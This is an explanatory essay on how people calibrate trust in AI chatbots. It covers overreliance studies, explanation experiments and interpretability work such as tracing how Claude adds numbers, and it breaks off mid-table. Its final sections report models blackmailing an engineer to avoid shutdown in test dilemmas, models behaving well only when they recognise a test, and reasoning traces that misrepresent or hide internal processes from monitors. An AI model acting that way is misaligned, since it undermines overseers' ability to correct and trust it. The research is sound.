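### Marking one's own answers

People also overestimate how well they did on a test when they had AI's help. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments led by Aalto University. About 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from the admission exam for American law schools, half of them with ChatGPT. They then estimated how well they had done, and could earn extra money for accurate estimates.

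ChatGPT improved people's test scores, but users of all abilities overestimated how well they had done. The usual pattern without AI, in which people who do badly on such tests overrate themselves the most, disappeared.

Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often they pasted the question in and accepted the answer. Somebody who works through a logic puzzle unaided usually notices getting stuck, which is a clue that the answer may be wrong. Pasting the puzzle into a chatbot removes this clue, because the answer is fluent whether the question is hard or easy. The researchers suggest that several exchanges per question might give people more to judge by, though they had not yet tested this.

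People with higher AI literacy were more overconfident. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, had expected them to judge their performance better, and suggested that such knowledge may be too technical to help people work well with AI. But the news item also describes them as users who considered themselves AI literate. If they rated their own literacy, the result may partly mean that people who think highly of their knowledge also think highly of their scores.

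### From one success to the next task

Even a user who knows exactly which answers were right has to judge how well the AI will answer other questions. The plumber may assume that a chatbot can answer an easy tax question if it answered a hard one well, because this is usually true of accountants.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and asked whether they wanted to change their prediction. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and literature.

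For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing an answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. A good answer about physics, for example, might raise their expectations for elementary maths but not for Japanese literature. The changes were regular enough that a small language model trained on earlier judgements could predict from the wording of two questions whether a change would occur.

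But a language model's abilities need not follow the same pattern. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both correctly concludes that A is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B is good at all mathematics.

What the user then experiences depends on which questions go to each model:

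share of answers that are right = sum over all questions of h(x) × t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. If the user gives A 100 arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. B can do everything A can and more, but it has a worse record if the user gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, because it gets only 200 of the 300 right, or 67%.

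B gives 100 more right answers than A, and also 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with A, the weaker model. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes did a lot of harm, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people too confident in them.

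The participants judged unnamed models from one answer at a time, so their judgments are first impressions rather than the opinions of experienced users. The largest models of 2024 are also weak by today's standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but this also gives users fewer chances to discover where the mistakes are.

People also have to generalise from failures. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 users in Germany, Switzerland and nearby countries how false statements by chatbots had affected their trust. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20%, and a lot for 31%. The answers are self-reported, and the survey itself showed users an example of a false statement. After seeing it, one person wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

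That is a very broad conclusion to draw from one mistake. But unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean that users failed to learn. Most of them already knew that chatbots invent things, and someone who expects one answer in ten to be wrong has little reason to change their mind after seeing a wrong answer.

About a tenth of the participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. This is a sensible rule for when to check the chatbot's answers, though it makes no sense as an estimate of accuracy, because the chatbot doesn't become less accurate when the question is more important.

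### When people do learn

A quiz tournament came much closer to the conditions under which people might learn which AI systems to believe. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and competed over 24 matches with the help of 16 AI systems. The teams knew the systems only by nicknames and had no information about their ability. Before each round, each team picked two systems as teammates.

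On one type of question, the humans first agreed on their own answer. They then saw an answer from each of their two AI teammates, with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly picked AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

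The teams also got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, picking the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Blind deference would have produced about 50%, so by the end they must have been telling good answers from bad. Some of the rise may have other causes, since the early figure is strangely low and weaker teams had dropped out by the knockout rounds at the end of the tournament. But the teams' choices of teammates also suggest that they learned, since they tended to pick the more accurate systems earlier without being told which those were.

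On the other type of question, an AI teammate could answer without asking the humans, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could silence it for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine gained points by doing so. They silenced AI teammates up to 30% more often on subjects where AI did badly, such as music, so they were learning something about where it fails and not only how often. But only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost them points.

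Even with good feedback, teams stuck with their own wrong answer 64.5% of the time when one AI teammate repeated it and the other had the right one. The plumber could make the same mistake if he asked two chatbots and believed whichever one agreed with him.

The quiz players repeatedly used the same systems and found out quickly and clearly whether each answer was right. They also committed to their own answer first, so they could see whether the AI had improved on it. The skin-cancer participants never learned the right answers. METR's developers got prompt feedback on their code but none on whether AI saved them time, and they misjudged the time. Experience seems to calibrate people's trust in AI only for the things they get feedback on.

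For an ordinary user, this varies from one question to the next:

| What the plumber asks | When he would notice a mistake |
|---|---|
| How to word a reminder to a customer who hasn't paid | As soon as he reads it |
| Which valve fits an old boiler | That afternoon, when he tries to fit it |
| Whether his van lease is deductible | Years later, if the tax office checks |

Within weeks, he could become good at judging the chatbot's letters and its answers about valves. If he generalises as Vafa's participants did, he may also trust its tax advice, even though he has had almost no feedback on it.

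He can supply some himself by writing down his own answer before he asks, and by checking a few of the chatbot's answers each month against the official guidance, including ones that look fine. Nobody has yet tested whether this habit works over months. The quiz sessions lasted about two hours, and Gor and colleagues note that people who work with AI for longer might learn to judge it better or become overconfident after a run of good answers.

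## Experiments on how explanations change reliance

The plumber may wait years to find out whether his chatbot was right about his van lease, but he can ask it for an explanation straight away. An explanation could make up for some of the missing feedback if it helped him tell good advice from bad, but it could also just make him more likely to do whatever the chatbot recommends. Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs depends mainly on whether the explanation gives people something they can check.

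### Explaining an answer and explaining a system

The chatbot might explain its answer about the lease by citing a page of official guidance that allows the deduction for vans used only for work. The plumber can open the page, see whether the rule is there and remember that he also drives the van to football. But he learns nothing from the citation about when the chatbot gets other questions wrong.

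By contrast, the reason the chatbot gave him an old mileage rate is an explanation of the system. It lets him predict which other figures may be out of date, but it doesn't settle whether the lease is deductible.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes explaining each recommendation from explaining the whole model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) separates making a model's decisions understandable to users from finding out how the model works inside. Most of the experiments with users concern explanations of single answers. A chatbot that displays its reasoning seems to explain both the answer and the system, but the displayed reasoning may not match what happened inside the model.

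### Why early results looked better than they were

In many early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than people working alone, and also more accurate than people using its advice. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have improved their results.

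For example, suppose an AI system gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Explanations raise the share of its right answers that people follow from 80% to 90%, and the share of its wrong answers from 50% to 70%. People have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two shares has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20. The explanations can still seem to help, because people now follow eight more right answers and only four more wrong ones.

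Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission exam. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

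On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations made no detectable difference overall on the other tasks either. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by a person as explanations worked no better than the AI's own.

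Book reviews were an exception. On those, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without thinking, making them think before they can accept anything might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute that would taste similar. A simulated AI recommended which ingredient to replace, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the right one and picked another.

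Some participants saw the recommendation and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the recommendation. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation immediately chose the ingredient it recommended 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. The three ways of slowing people down did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

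When the AI was wrong, people who had to slow down found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw explanations immediately and 49% for people with no AI. Across all the questions, slowing people down did not make them more accurate. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that it also made people follow less of the AI's good advice.

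People who were better at resisting bad advice tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it again, which gives companies a reason not to build such designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that similar interruptions, such as checklists, come from medicine and aviation, and that too many can increase mental effort and worsen performance. Unlike a pilot, who has to complete the checklist, a plumber who finds a chatbot annoying can switch to another one.

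### Making answers easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and if checking is about as hard as doing the task themselves, many will accept the answer unchecked. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

Five studies with 731 people in total tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the line instead of solving the maze.

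Drawing the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, so their theory was only partly right about where the benefit would begin.

The researchers also changed how easy the explanations were to check. One version gave the route as a written list of directions, which people had to trace onto the maze. Another drew the route in a different colour after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when they paid people more for correct answers.

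These mazes are an unusually good case for explanations, because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. A plumber may see no obvious mistake in a chatbot's argument for a wrong tax deduction. A link to the right paragraph of the tax guidance could save him an hour of searching, but checking ten paragraphs of argument might take him longer than reading the guidance himself.

### Longer explanations

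Language models can explain their answers at whatever length people want. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how these explanations affect people's confidence in the answers. They showed 301 people questions on school and professional subjects or general trivia, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

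The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Chatbots don't normally show users these probabilities. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 75–78% of the time with the models' own confidence and only 59–60% of the time with people's estimates, compared with 50% for random ratings. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but people didn't get much of it from the explanations.

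In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the typical long version had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. A third version, of about nine words, stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

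The researchers also varied how certain the answers sounded, regardless of how confident the model was. People were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of honest wording, they then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation from selected judgements, and no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

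On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording did not make those answers more accurate, because people who suspected that the model was wrong rarely knew the right answer. When participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Unlike the participants, the plumber can take a doubtful answer to his accountant.

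Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may make explanations too convincing, because people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. If so, the problem has a similar cause to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Many chatbots now work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies often show users this reasoning trace or a summary of it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 US adults ten law-school-admission problems and an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw the answers with summaries of its reasoning, and the third saw the full traces before they could reveal the answers. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got only half of them right.

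| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but did not help people solve more problems. This is the cleanest comparison, because both groups used GPT-5.

The people who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, but the traces may not be the reason. GPT-5 shows only summaries, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got the same number of the ten problems right, but one may have written more clearly or made more convincing mistakes. This group also had to press a button to see each answer. The researchers hoped this would encourage people to think for themselves, so they doubt that it explains the lower scores.

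Every group overestimated its score by about two problems, and people's estimates were barely related to how well they had done. People who said they planned and monitored their own thinking when they used AI overestimated themselves slightly more than others. In the Aalto experiments with ChatGPT, people who considered themselves AI literate had shown a similar pattern. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use also tended to overestimate themselves more, and their interest and excitement explained the overestimates better than trust did.

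Participants' written comments afterwards suggest that they often did not use the traces to check the chatbot's answers. In the full-trace group, about 35% mainly used the chatbot as a source of answers, while 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's. One participant said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". In the summary group, the shares were about 28% and 29%.

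In their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted and found that explanations reduce over-reliance more when they take less effort to check. Fernandes and colleagues take them to have predicted that effortful explanations would reduce over-reliance, and so think their own results contradict that work. But if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a long trace that people skim is roughly the kind of explanation that should fail.

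### Arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared more kinds of explanation in a smaller experiment. High school graduates saw hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They had studied these subjects but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

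| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

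People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. They accepted wrong answers most often when they saw only an argument for it, even more often than when they saw no explanation. This makes sense, because someone who reads only the case for an answer has to think of the objections without help.

The difference in the last column was as large for full traces as for the paired arguments, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the paired arguments truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. The paired arguments would be the better choice where a wrong answer does a lot of harm.

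All these differences need to be tested again with more people. The 25 participants in each group judged only about 100 wrong answers in total, so chance alone could easily have produced the seven-point gap between the paired arguments and no explanation.

The participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the traces only 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they contained no information about how the first model had worked. People seem to have confused a clear argument that the answer was right with an explanation of how the AI reached it.

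When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Confusing traces may therefore have made people usefully cautious, while clear ones made them too trusting.

### Which signs are worth trusting

An explanation can help the plumber only if it contains something that appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. This is the same likelihood ratio that determines whether use is evidence of understanding. Say that 80% of the chatbot's tax answers are right, and that the plumber looks at one of three signs in its explanation:

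| Sign | Share of right answers with it | Share of wrong answers with it | Chance that an answer with it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear and well written | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| It has a link to official guidance | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| He opens the link and the page supports the answer | 90% | 15% | 96% |

The figures are invented, but they show how an explanation can make somebody more confident without making them better informed. Clear writing is a reasonable sign of competence in an accountant, who would struggle to write fluently about a rule she didn't know. But a language model can easily write fluently whether it is right or wrong. If the plumber takes its fluency as a sign of competence, he will become more confident in good and bad answers alike.

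The third sign works because the page usually doesn't support a wrong answer. If he opens the page and it doesn't support the answer, the chance that the answer is right falls from 80% to 32%. The routes drawn in the mazes worked the same way, since every wrong route crossed a wall.

Contradictions can also reveal errors. When the plumber got two opposite answers about his van lease, he could tell that at least one was wrong without knowing any tax law. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. In the same experiment, sources and inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers.

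### Teaching people how AI works

An explanation of the system could help the plumber learn which signs to ignore. If he learned that a chatbot can write fluently about rules while getting them wrong, he might stop treating good prose as evidence of accuracy. Chiang and Yin tested lessons of this general kind in 2022. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) reports that people who had been taught about machine learning relied on models when the models performed well, and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed.

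That is the right kind of result, because the lessons made people more selective rather than just more or less trusting. But Haritz and colleagues give no figures for the size of the effect, and the lessons were about machine learning models in general, so the result doesn't show whether they would help somebody judge a chatbot's tax advice.

Other research measures only how much people trust AI. In one study, people with better digital skills trusted medical AI more, while those who knew more about AI trusted it less. Less trust is an improvement only if people mostly withdraw it from bad advice. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which several ways of making people more careful with language models reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

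Haritz and colleagues also describe a curve in which beginners tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge trust it about the right amount, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. The claim about beginners fits badly with the studies by Tully and colleagues, in which people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. The claim about very experienced users is plausible if heavy users gain confidence from using AI without learning where it fails.

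Lessons might also stop people from giving up on a good system too early. Haritz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but became more willing to use one if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Haritz and colleagues take this as a reason to teach students how models work, so that they expect some mistakes. But adjusting a forecast doesn't teach anyone how the algorithm produced it, so these experiments are better evidence for giving people control than for explaining the system.

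People can also learn rules from a lesson without understanding them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes tutorials, based on a machine learning model, that taught people to spot deceptive writing. Participants found the training useful but could not see why certain features were signs of deception. Someone who has learned only a list of suspicious words will struggle when deceptive writers use different ones.

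Haritz and colleagues want students to sort examples by hand, build a simple model and explain its mistakes, but they have not yet tested whether this improves reliance. Most existing lessons require much less. In a review they cite, 69 of the 89 school activities on learning from labelled examples had students only use a model, without changing it or working through its steps.

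## What the developers of AI models understand about them

The plumber can't explain how his chatbot works, and he can't reliably learn when to believe it from a year of use or from its own explanations. He could still have good reason to rely on it if its developers understood it, just as airline passengers rely on engineers who understand the plane. People with technical training disagree about whether the developers understand it.

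### The argument that makers must understand what they made

Mises Wire's *Can We Understand AI?* responds to a podcast in which Jordan Peterson and his guest called ChatGPT too complex to understand. The article calls it odd to say that people can't understand something they made. Anyone with a copy of a model can see exactly which numbers it multiplies and adds, and every step is defined. The article concludes that people know the inner workings of these models better than those of any other system of similar complexity.

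Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, similarly calls deep learning a "white box" in a blog post for Communications of the ACM. In her view, networks seem mysterious because people expect to find human concepts in them. Someone examining an image classifier for dogs may look for one part that detects wet noses and another that detects fur, but a network need not recognise dogs by the same features people use. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, concepts that nobody would now expect to find in a network.

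Others point to results. Engineers keep making models better, which would be hard to do if they had no idea how the models worked.

Developers have excellent access to their models. They can read every number in a model, repeat a calculation exactly, and change one number to see what happens. A neuroscientist can do none of this with a brain. But checking every multiplication would not tell developers why a model gave a plumber a wrong answer. Making something doesn't guarantee understanding it either. People bred new varieties of apple long before anyone had heard of genes.

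Mises Wire also argues that the most accurate models are the most understandable, because a model is a tool for understanding data. This is true of a physicist's model of the atom, which is simple enough for a person to reason with. But if a model consists of billions of numbers, a person who wants to understand the data has to understand the model too.

### The argument that nobody understands it

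Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. When a language model summarises a financial document, for example, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake.

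Amodei compares developing a model to growing a plant. A gardener can choose the species, water the plant and put up a trellis, but can't determine its exact shape. Developers likewise choose the conditions of training, but not the mechanisms that emerge inside the model.

Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is an exaggeration. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines before they knew the underlying science. Amodei's own footnote is more moderate, comparing AI models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Mises Wire is talking mainly about the rules of the calculation and Amodei about the reasons for a particular output, so both can be mostly right.

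### What developers know at each level

Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people must know what the code that defines and trains a network does, because somebody has to write it. Gyges adds that they don't know in advance what the training will produce, and discover most of it by trial and error.

For the plumber's chatbot, the levels look like this:

| Question | What the developers know |
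|---|---|
| What calculation does the network perform? | All of it, exactly |
| How did the weights get their values? | The whole procedure, but not what most of the weights contribute |
| How well will a larger model predict text? | A good forecast of the average |
| How does the chatbot tend to treat people? | A rough forecast, based on its training and on tests |
| Why did it give two answers about the van lease? | At best, part of the reason |
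| What will it do in a situation unlike any they tested? | Often only a guess |

The forecast of average performance is possible because error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more data, more weights and more computing power. A common way to write the curve is

error = E + a / Cᵇ

where C is the amount of computing and E is the error that would remain however much computing the developers used. They estimate E, a and b from smaller models. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing would remove about 11% of the avoidable error.

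Developers often express this error as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published figures showing how its models have improved on this measure. But perplexity is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a new model could have a lower perplexity because it is better at chemistry and still be worse at tax.

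Developers also explain models' behavior in terms of character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, a user who talks to a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story. The account resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but it also explains where the character came from and therefore what kind of training might change it. It can help developers predict whether the chatbot will be polite to an angry customer, but not whether it will get the mileage rate right.

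Individual answers are the hardest to explain because each word depends on all the words before it and on billions of weights. Gyges doubts that a short explanation always exists. If training has packed a network as efficiently as possible, the only complete explanation of what it does may be the network itself. Partial explanations can still be useful, and researchers have found some good ones.

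### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers simple questions, including sums. Anthropic released this small model in October 2024.

The units inside a model, called neurons, often seem to do several unrelated jobs, so studying them one at a time reveals little. The researchers trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal activity with 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. For each question, they traced which features influenced which others, then checked these links by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

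For example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at the same time:

1. The approximate route combines "about 36" with "about 60" and produces "the sum is near 92".
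2. The exact route handles only the last digits. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it leads to "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results combine to give 95.

The approximate route is off by three, but this error doesn't change the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest the estimate is the true sum as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

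The feature for adding 6 and 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, and the model's prediction changed to 1998, as they expected.

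This is mechanistic explanatory understanding. The researchers could say what the model would do in a changed case, which is the hardest part of Hills's test. Their results also count against Hill's view that looking for meaningful parts in a network is misguided, since the researchers found a part for Texas and changed the model's answer by replacing it. But Hill was right that networks need not divide up a problem as people do. The model adds "about 36" to "about 60" while working out the last digit separately, which is not how children are taught to add.

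Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by something like turning a clock hand. The two descriptions could be compatible. On a dial marked from 0 to 9, moving nine places forward from 6 ends at 5, which is the last digit of 6 + 9.

Knowing the mechanism can also reveal mistakes that a track record would probably miss. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes work by Quirke and Barez on a tiny model that adds five-digit numbers. It failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where carrying a 1 from the last column forces a carry in each of the other four. This needs the last digits to add up to at least ten, which happens 45% of the time, and each of the other four pairs to add up to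 exactly nine, which happens about 10% of the time. The chance is therefore about

0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045

or one random sum in 22,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 67,000 random sums to have a 95% chance of meeting even one. Someone who knew that the model couldn't pass a carry along that far could find a failure with the first sum they tried.

### Asking the model how it did it

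Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the tracing showed the same two routes as before, one computing an approximate sum and the other the exact last digit.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text, while it learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections gave the right answer. Nothing in that process required the model's explanation to match the way it adds.

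The model's account correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. This matters if someone wants to know where the model is likely to go wrong. If it really used the school method, it should be less likely to make a mistake on 31 + 64, which involves no carrying, than on 36 + 59. But it used two routes, and the approximate one could be too far off in either sum, so we can't assume that 31 + 64 is safer. Similarly, if the plumber's chatbot cites a real tax rule for its answer about his lease, he shouldn't conclude that the rule produced the answer.

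One false account doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves. This model was small and is now old, and it gave its explanation after answering. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and that text can affect the answer because the model takes in everything it has written so far. A model that writes out column addition may actually be using that method. But Lindsey and colleagues report that written reasoning often misrepresents the internal process too.

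Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who depend on reading a model's reasoning could therefore learn less from it as models improve.

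### What interpretability can do in late 2026

Successes like the work on addition were not typical. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how early success with features in 2023 led researchers to hope they could map whole models, but this hope faded over the next two years. Different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. The maps were generally no better than simpler methods for practical jobs such as lie detection.

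Two leading teams have since changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. In December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but it now focuses on work that could help make AI safer immediately or within about 18 months.

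One practical use of examining a model's internals is to find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time on one test. When they suppressed the internal signs that it recognised the test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The suppression may have affected the model in other ways, so its misbehaviour rate in real use may not be 8%. But further perfect scores on the same test would not have revealed the problem.

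A newer method turns a model's internal state into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

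This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could help reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. This precaution is sensible because the describer is a language model and could write fluently about things that aren't there.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers had thought. The blogger thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks that about 90% of the neurons in a model called Qwen3-32B have one main function. Some people at OpenAI hailed this as a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers reacted more calmly. If the finding holds up, researchers may be able to study neurons directly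 instead of building a second network to imitate them. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

### What developers cannot yet predict

Developers most need to predict how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. Alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, shows how hard such prediction is.

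In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the amount of training text in tokens:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
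|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
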